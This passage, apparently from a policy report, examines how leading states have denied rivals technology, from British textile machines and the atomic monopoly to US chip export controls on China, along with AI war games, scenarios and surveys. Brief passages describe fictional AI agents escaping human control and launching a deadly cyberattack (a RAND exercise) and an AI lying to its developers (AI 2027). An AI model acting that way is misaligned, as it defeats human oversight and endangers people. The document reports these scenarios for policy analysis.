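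Britain let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 but kept its ban on exporting many machines until 1843. In the meantime, the Board of Trade ruled on individual applications to export machinery, much as officials do under modern export controls. Cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell them. According to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* (Grace's Guide), many industrialists also objected that the bans encouraged other countries to develop their own machines.

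It is hard to say how much time the bans gained. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* says that the timing of the transfer to Philadelphia depended on market forces and technical obstacles as well as on efforts to help or hinder it. Britain remained the world's leading cotton manufacturer for decades after 1843, which suggests that its lead had never depended mainly on the ban.

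### The atomic monopoly

No country has come closer to winning a technology race outright than the United States did with the atomic bomb. It tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, and nobody else could make one for just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949.

The Americans began by trying to buy up uranium ore, the raw material for the atomic bomb. In June 1944 they and the British created the Combined Development Trust under General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes it as an effort to control the world market in the ore. The Belgian Congo was the main source, supplying 68 percent of what the project had acquired by the start of 1947, according to *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. In December 1945, Groves (1945) told Robert Patterson,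 the Secretary of War, that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

This figure exaggerated how well the Trust could keep uranium from a rival, because it counted existing production but not the deposits a determined government could find. Groves noted large, lower-grade deposits in Sweden that the group did not control. Soviet teams seized uranium in defeated Germany, expanded mining in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, and prospected at home. The early shortage probably delayed the Soviet program, since its first reactor, which started in December 1946, relied partly on captured German uranium.

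Congress tried to protect the knowledge as well. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb and whose government had been promised further cooperation. The law came too late to keep the design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given it to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958.

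In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition, which is the commitment problem again, and the plan was never adopted.

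### Why there was no preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In an early 1946 memorandum, Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Some Air Force officers held similar views, and in August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, argued in a public speech for starting a war to secure peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech. NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a large American military build-up, rejected preventive war, and so did President Eisenhower's administration in 1954.

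The objections were practical as well as moral. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that even a planned attack with 133 bombs would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

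The Americans also thought they had more time. The CIA's history quotes an October 1946 estimate that the Soviet Union would probably produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Analysts kept that forecast without major change until the Soviet test. In 1948 Groves was still telling magazine readers that Soviet industry and science could not come close to repeating the Manhattan Project. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says predictions of when the monopoly would end were a crucial influence on policy. A government that expects several more years of safety has little reason to start a war now, so overconfidence may have made the late 1940s less dangerous.

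The Soviet government did not announce its successful atomic test. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *International History of the Atomic Monopoly*, the Americans had no idea anything had happened until their detection system picked up radiation five days later, on September 3. They then needed up to two more weeks to be sure. An AI breakthrough inside a laboratory would release no radiation for rivals to detect.

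### The Cold War embargo

In 1949 the United States and its allies also founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* explains that computers were a particular concern. The committee had 17 members at its peak and lasted until 1994, far longer than the atomic monopoly.

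The United States and its allies disagreed about how strictly to limit trade with the Soviet bloc. *The Crumbling Embargo?* finds that the allies sold the bloc rapidly growing amounts of machinery in the 1960s, while the United States kept stricter controls. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, Reagan dropped the sanctions within five months, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline. Other goods reached the bloc through third countries, and The Insider describes one route through Austria. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

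The CIA (1981) had judged that restrictions on non-military trade would make Soviet economic problems appreciably worse if the West broadly supported and sustained them. Short of a comprehensive embargo, cutting off oil and gas equipment would do the most damage. The United States would achieve little with any of these measures if it acted alone.

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed judging export controls by whether they weaken the other country's military enough to justify their cost, as quoted in AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that U.S. controls cost the country 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year, and concluded that they had not significantly improved American security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. No comparable figure exists for the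 harm to the Soviet Union, because central planning held back Soviet industry at the same time and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

The embargo probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing, since Soviet engineers could not simply buy the machines or the tools to make them. The Soviet government's decision in the late 1960s to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, also tied them to an aging design. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation, and the Soviet Union never caught up.

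### Who attacks nuclear programmes

Governments have occasionally gone beyond withholding technology and used force. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a state without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s.

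*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. The 2010 version identifies three things that make a country a more likely target: a history of violent conflict with the potential attacker, a highly authoritarian government, and foreign policy interests that conflict with the attacker's. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, an effect nearly three times its standard error. This confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

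Fuhrmann and Kreps find no support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. Fuhrmann's own case histories seem to contradict this. He writes that the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean sites partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and that Indian leaders called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because they feared condemnation. The findings probably differ because the statistics count attacks and serious plans together. A government that fears retaliation may still draw up a plan, and the fear may matter only when it has to decide whether to order the attack.

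### The strike on China that did not happen

The best-documented plan of this kind concerned China, which was far behind the United States but too large to attack lightly. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing its nuclear sites or sending in paramilitary teams, and discussed these options with Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Burr and Richelson report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that Kennedy talked of an "anonymous airplane" that might carry out the attack, so the appeal of an untraceable attack long predates cyberattacks. In July 1963 Kennedy also had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, though historians disagree about whether he had a joint strike in mind.

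Planning for a strike on China's nuclear facilities became more detailed under President Johnson. In April 1964 Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, sent the White House a paper, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But an official review, *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, repeated the paper's warning that conventional bombing would have to be relatively heavy to work. The Soviet government was also not interested in helping.

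A strike also seemed less necessary as officials studied what a Chinese bomb would change. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes the study's argument that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance between the two countries, and that the United States could continue its existing policies. In the bargaining model's terms, the expected shift in power was too small to justify a war. By September 15, 1964, Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike. China tested its bomb a month later. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, but it also held back.

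### What the attacks achieved

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid had mixed results, though supporters of preventive attacks often cite it as a success. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. American bombers damaged many of its nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, but Fuhrmann notes that they missed others because the United States did not know about them. UN inspectors found and dismantled most of what was left.

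Israel bombed Syria's unfinished reactor at al Kibar in 2007. The Syrians bulldozed the remains, and their nuclear programme does not seem to have revived. Good Authority, a political science blog, points out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, whereas Iran had spread its programme across several sites.

Iran's nuclear program has also suffered nearly every kind of attack. In 2009 and 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 of its centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year. Two months of renewed war in 2026, fought mainly against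 conventional military targets, did not change that estimate, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

| Attack | What the attackers hit | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1943 | The main source of heavy water for the German programme | Production fell behind by a few months |
| Iraq, 1981 | One unfinished reactor | Slower technical route, but a secret weapons programme |
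| Syria, 2007 | One unfinished reactor | No known revival |
| Iran, 2009–10 | Centrifuges, by computer worm | About 1,000 machines broken, later replaced |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants and other sites | About six months added to the time needed for a bomb |
| Iran, 2026 | Mainly conventional forces, some nuclear sites | No further change by May 2026 |

Other estimates of the setback from the June 2025 strikes vary widely. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at "maybe a few months", while President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission spoke of "many years", according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different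 things. Iran could be able to build one bomb quickly even if rebuilding its whole nuclear industry would take years.

The actual interruption has lasted longer than six months. In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said his inspectors had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Iran may be delaying repairs because it expects to be bombed again. But it still appears to have about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten weapons after further processing. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iranian personnel can probably still reach part of the stockpile.

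The attacks have also made the programme harder to monitor, because Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is. This weakens the comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja draw between MAIM and American action against Iran, because the attack removed much of the knowledge that such a strategy needs.

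### How often leaders attack strong rivals

Leaders have been much more willing to withhold technology than to attack a rival that could hit back hard. Besides the British and American cases, the Soviet Union broke a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. Attacks outside a wider war have mainly targeted Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. On at least six occasions, officials discussed attacking a strong or well-protected rival, but their government held back: the United States against the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, the Soviet Union against China, and India and Pakistan against each other.

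Six cases are too few for a reliable base rate. Even if the true chance of an attack were 39 percent in each case, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attacks in six cases. The cases are also not independent, because the United States made three of the decisions. Iran is hard to classify because it was weaker than its attackers but could still do serious harm. During the 2026 war, it choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. If Iran counts as a strong rival, restraint is less dependable than the older cases suggest.

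Lists of attacks and near-attacks leave out rivals that nobody thought of attacking and plans that are still secret. The better-known stories of denial also overrepresent leaders who withheld technology. Leaders often share a technology when they want allies or customers, so it would be wrong to conclude that every leader tries to keep its rivals down. In 1952 the American company AT&T began licensing the transistor to other firms, including foreign ones, for a $25,000 advance on royalties. From 1953 the US government helped dozens of countries start civilian nuclear research.

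The time followers needed to catch up varies a great deal.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, 1771 | United States, 1790 | 19 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Britain, 1952 | 7 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | China, 1964 | 19 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 |
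| IBM System/360 and its copies | United States, 1964 | Soviet Union, early 1970s | 7 or 8 |

These gaps are longer than the delays that denial caused, because every follower would have needed some time anyway. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos and friendly relations with Washington, yet it took three years longer to test a bomb than the Soviet Union, the rival that the Americans most wanted to stop. The Soviet Union had excellent spies, but it also put far more money and labour into the project. A follower's determination and resources may matter more than what the leader withholds.

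### How far AI resembles these cases

A trained AI model is easier to steal than any of the earlier technologies. Slater had to remember how a machine worked and then build it, and Soviet engineers who had the American bomb design still needed reactors and plutonium. Someone who steals a model needs only chips to run it. Secrecy laws failed to protect knowledge that was much harder to copy, so they are unlikely to protect models for long unless security is far better than it was at Los Alamos.

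Chips are a better target for denial than uranium was. The Soviet Union got around the Combined Development Trust, which had 97 percent of uranium output, by mining its own ore, whereas a country cut off from the few companies that make the best chips would have to manufacture its own. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* contrasts the spinning jenny, an early cotton-spinning machine that was simple enough to copy, with chipmaking equipment, which has thousands of parts from several countries. The commentary adds that foreign firms now go to great lengths to obey American rules, whereas British officials could barely control their own ports. Still, a supplier's market share shows only how much a rival loses today. The number of years the rival would need to build its own supply matters more, and CoCom's history suggests that this depends on whether every country with a suitable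 supplier keeps to the embargo.

Quantity also matters more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. A few bombs were enough to deter an enemy, so the Soviet Union got much of what it wanted from the bomb soon after 1949, even though the United States had many more. An AI power with a tenth of its rival's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally good model. Denying a follower chips can therefore still hurt it after it has matched the leader's best model, whereas denying uranium did much less harm to a country that already had a few bombs.

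Private companies lead in AI, as they did in British machinery but not in the Manhattan Project. AI companies want to sell abroad, and the British machine makers' long campaign against the export ban shows how such firms can gradually weaken a government's will to restrict exports. The historical cases are less informative about how companies treat one another, because governments made nearly all the decisions.

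The largest difference with AI may be how much a delay is worth. American intelligence estimated that the strikes of June 2025 set Iran's nuclear programme back by roughly six months, which was short compared with the decades Iran had spent on it. Delaying China's AI development by six months would nearly double America's lead, which is only six to ten months on demanding work. Whether that would be worth a war or an embargo depends on how fast AI is advancing at the time.

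## War games, simulations and surveys

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival that is a few months from AGI, so researchers study how the decision might go in other ways. Some ask officials and experts to act it out, while others write stories about the race or ask the public what it would prefer. None of these methods can predict what a government will do, but they can show which beliefs make people want to hold a rival back.

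### Advising the president

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Each session lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play the senior members of the US National Security Council, who have to agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future unfolds over two turns. When the first report on the series came out in October 2025, the centre had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

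Six groups played Two Moonshots, the scenario that bears most directly on denial. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

Players often recommended speeding up American AI work by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. Some wanted to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players were more divided about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while players who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

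Predd and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among players to their beliefs about first-mover advantage. Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable. Players' views also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI, so several of these arguments were partly about how to define it.

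The link between belief and policy is plausible, but the exercises can't show which comes first. Someone who already favours confronting China may find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. In a better test, the organisers would tell half the groups that the lead would last for years and the other half that it would disappear within six months, then compare their advice.

Nobody plays China in the scenario, either. The designers wrote both turns in advance, so a player who recommends sabotage never faces retaliation, and one who recommends a deal never learns whether Beijing would accept it. Players also start from a list of options prepared by their fictional staffs. The exercises are good evidence of what worries American policy people and of the first move they might want to make, but they provide little evidence about the second move, where most of the danger lies in theories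 of preventive attack. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and the format is better suited to preparedness.

### When nobody knows who attacked

In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it for the whole first turn. Four groups played it in 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 players in the fourth group had worked in government, but only one of the 12 in the third had.

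The advice depended on whom the players suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war, and wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it spread.

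Players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive choices, even disruptive ones. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Any group that had mobilised against China in the Taiwan Strait would then have needed China's close cooperation, which the United States could hardly request in the same week.

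This complicates the case for secret sabotage. An unidentified attacker may escape retaliation, as the theory of preventive attack assumes, but the victim may retaliate against somebody else. If Russia secretly damaged American data centres, for instance, Washington might well blame China, which has the more obvious motive. Both states considering covert sabotage and states likely to be suspected of it should weigh the risk that an attack could start a war between other countries.

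### Playing both sides

Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of role-playing exercises in Oxford and Cambridge, lets the rivals respond to each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, split into four teams representing the United States, China and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

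Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and they can keep those choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. Teams have scores for soft power, military power and cyber power. The top of the technology tree is "radically transformative AI", AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it has to roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

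| What players did | How often, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| States raced through companies that they funded or backed | In most games |
| States raced each other directly | In a large minority of games |
| Players stole AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner | In quite a few games |
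| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for the computing power | In about a third of the most recent games |
| Rivals agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together | In a few games |
| Someone then broke the agreement | Usually |
| A team held back finished transformative AI because of immediate safety worries | Never |

The last row is striking because facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game, and many of the players knew a lot about AI risk. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Some games did include a pause before anyone had reached AGI, and these tended to end better. People seem to find it easier to stop when AGI is still some way off.

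In these games, the runner-up was usually the attacker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that a state facing a rival's transformative AI will feel justified in striking if no treaty protects its independence. The runner-up sometimes started a conflict just as a well-prepared project was about to succeed. Careful safety work by the leader didn't remove the runner-up's fear of what the leader might do afterwards, which fits the commitment problem closely. The games can't settle whether leaders or followers are more dangerous, though. Burdette and Demelash expect a state to fight harder to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, but the games generally end when someone deploys transformative AI, so nobody gets to defend a monopoly.

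Attacks often did less than the attacker hoped. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI research without stopping it, and made the rivals trust each other less. Open war never improved the outcome. The teams lost data centres, researchers and safety work, and the survivors had a reason to rush. Cyber power was more useful, especially for theft. Late in the game, one bloc often had the best AI while the other had the best hackers, and a successful break-in on the final turn could erase a lead built over the whole game.

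Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the last turn. The rules help to produce this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that leads don't last. Sometimes a public breakthrough made the final step possible for everyone, and sometimes the facilitator introduced the breakthrough.

### How the rules shape the play

The long turns in Intelligence Rising probably make cooperation harder than it would be in reality. In the repeated version of the RAND race model, restraint lasts longer when each side can detect cheating and respond quickly. In Intelligence Rising, cheating can go unanswered for two years of game time, and a team that cheats on the final turn need not fear a response because the session is about to end. Agreements would probably fail under these rules even if the players were much friendlier.

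The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected, to make players question their assumptions, although actual progress has since been closer to the game's timetable than to the designers' forecasts. They left out the start-ups that went on to build many of the best models. The game also gives companies a reason to race ahead and create problems that governments must fix, so it is unsurprising that governments spent most sessions catching up.

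The players influence the results as much as the rules do. Most were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. They usually portrayed China as steady, at least as careful about safety as the United States, and so close to its technology companies that the government and company teams often planned their moves at the same table without being prompted. American companies often deceived their own government, and a change of president from a Democrat to a Republican tended to wreck trust and existing agreements. These patterns reflect what Western players believe about Beijing and Washington, but they are poor evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles.

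The evidence from the games is also limited. It comes from three facilitators, all of whom had helped design the game. They filled in a written report after only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied on memory for much of the rest, which is why the table has "quite a few" instead of a count.

Players in these games also face no real consequences for their mistakes, and some may start a nuclear war partly to see what would happen. The paid experiments on sabotage are only slightly better, because the sums were small. Real officials would also have months to argue with allies, lawyers and generals, rather than a few minutes around a table. These differences probably make players more willing than real leaders to attack openly. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the theft and deception in the games, because those have much less serious consequences for real governments than war does.

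### Stories about the race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional account of the race, in which a company called OpenBrain leads and China is only a few months behind. At the turning point, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them. The company has to decide whether to carry on or return to a less capable model, based on frightening but speculative evidence. The people deciding would also lose a good deal of power by slowing down. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

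*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to a teaching guide to the scenario. These helped its writers find weak points in the plot, but the scenario still shows only what they find plausible. Its characters race, and China stays a few months behind, because the writers think this would happen. They describe the scenario as one of many possible futures and say they are not recommending it.

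A scenario can describe a mechanism clearly enough for others to criticize it. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, company executives argue over whether to release a new model. Some want more time to fix its faults, while others point to the revenue and investment that go to whoever moves first. Ordinary commercial pressure is enough to keep the race going, even if none of the executives believes in world domination. Readers can check that claim against what companies do.

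Other writers have started from different assumptions and reached quite different outcomes. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios. In one, called "Cold War 2", decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, above all China. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI reaches a plateau, with models still failing at basic reasoning in 2026 and the frontier shifting to smaller, cheaper systems. That forecast has failed, since models have kept improving quickly, but it was a reasonable reminder that a race can become pointless if the technology stalls.

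### What the public and researchers want

Polls reach far more people than games do, though each person gives the question much less thought. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

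The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The two sponsors have very different aims, so one loaded question probably doesn't fully explain the public's preference for caution.

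But both choices were about speed and safety, and neither asked people to imagine China finishing first. Someone who would accept slower progress at home might change their mind if the rival kept going, which is the situation in a trust dilemma. Support for caution is also weak evidence of what people think about denial, because a person can want American companies to slow down and also want to keep chips from China, and may believe that restricting chips is what makes a slowdown possible. A pollster would have to ask about the two policies separately, and mention the drawbacks of each, to find out how many people support both.

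AI researchers were more evenly split when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 35 percent said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly than the current pace over the next five years, while about 38 percent chose a faster pace. The answers are now three years old, and the "current pace" in 2023 was much slower than today's.

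Experts' expectations about timing deserve particular caution. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and professional forecasters predicted AI's performance on various benchmarks and how much computing power developers would use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that all their forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were too low. In the RAND exercises, how drastic the players' advice was depended partly on how much time they thought they had. A government that trusted slow forecasts could therefore spend years seeing no need to obstruct its rivals, and then discover, with little time left to think, that one of them was close to winning the race.

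## What the United States has done to hold China back

The US government has been holding China back in AI since 2022, at the expense of some of the largest American companies. Joe Biden, a Democrat, and his Republican successor, Donald Trump, have both restricted China's access to AI chips, though Trump has also loosened the restrictions several times.

### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, set out the aim in a September 2022 speech (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced processors and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

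Under a sliding scale, a rival eventually gets better technology. If the best American chip is generation ten and the policy is to stay two generations ahead, the rival can buy generation eight now and generation ten once the Americans reach twelve. If the limit is fixed at generation eight, the lead grows every time American chips improve.

Sullivan also thought export controls could do more than keep dangerous goods from a rival. He said the restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had shown that controls could harm adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. But protecting American technology was only one of four parts of his strategy. Another was to speed up American progress by investing at home, including $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research.

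Three weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, says the long-term trend since then has been towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". It describes their purpose as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether military or civilian.

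### How a chip control works

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

The 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection in two processors, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but enough fast memory to run finished models well. BIS has had to keep revising its threshold because chip companies can design around a published one.

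A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China has to apply for a licence. Officials refuse almost every application under a presumption of denial, but consider each one on its merits under case-by-case review. The government can therefore relax a control considerably without changing the threshold.

Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology, software or equipment. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, the rule reaches even companies with no other connection to the United States.

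Restrictions on equipment probably matter more in the long run than restrictions on chips. A chip is out of date within a few years, but the machines that make chips can run for a decade or more. Suppose one set of machines can make 100,000 AI chips a year for ten years. Refusing to sell a rival the machines would deprive it of up to a million chips, compared with 100,000 if it were refused a single year's output. It would also deprive the rival of a way to replace the chips it cannot buy.

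The 2022 rule covered American chipmaking tools and barred Americans from supporting the most advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential machines that the United States does not, added their own controls in 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. As with CoCom in the Cold War, the strength of the embargo depends on the cooperation of countries that would earn money by leaving it.

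### Steps forward and back

Of the main decisions since 2022, the ones that loosened the controls all came between May 2025 and January 2026.

| Date | American decision | Change for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New threshold catches the A800 and H800; Chinese-owned firms need licences wherever they are | Tighter |
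| January 2025 | Diffusion rule extends chip licensing to most of the world | Tighter, if enforced |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The government says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends trade blacklists to subsidiaries | Tighter |
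| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 sales to China considered case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in other countries; Megaspeed blacklisted | Tighter |

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last week in office. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom. It also created a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. American companies and allied governments protested. Just before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced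 that it would not enforce it.

The announcement left some exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a licence for advanced chips even if it receives them outside China. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance saying that the requirement still applied. If Chinese companies did get chips this way, American officials had left the gap open for a year through poor communication rather than as a concession.

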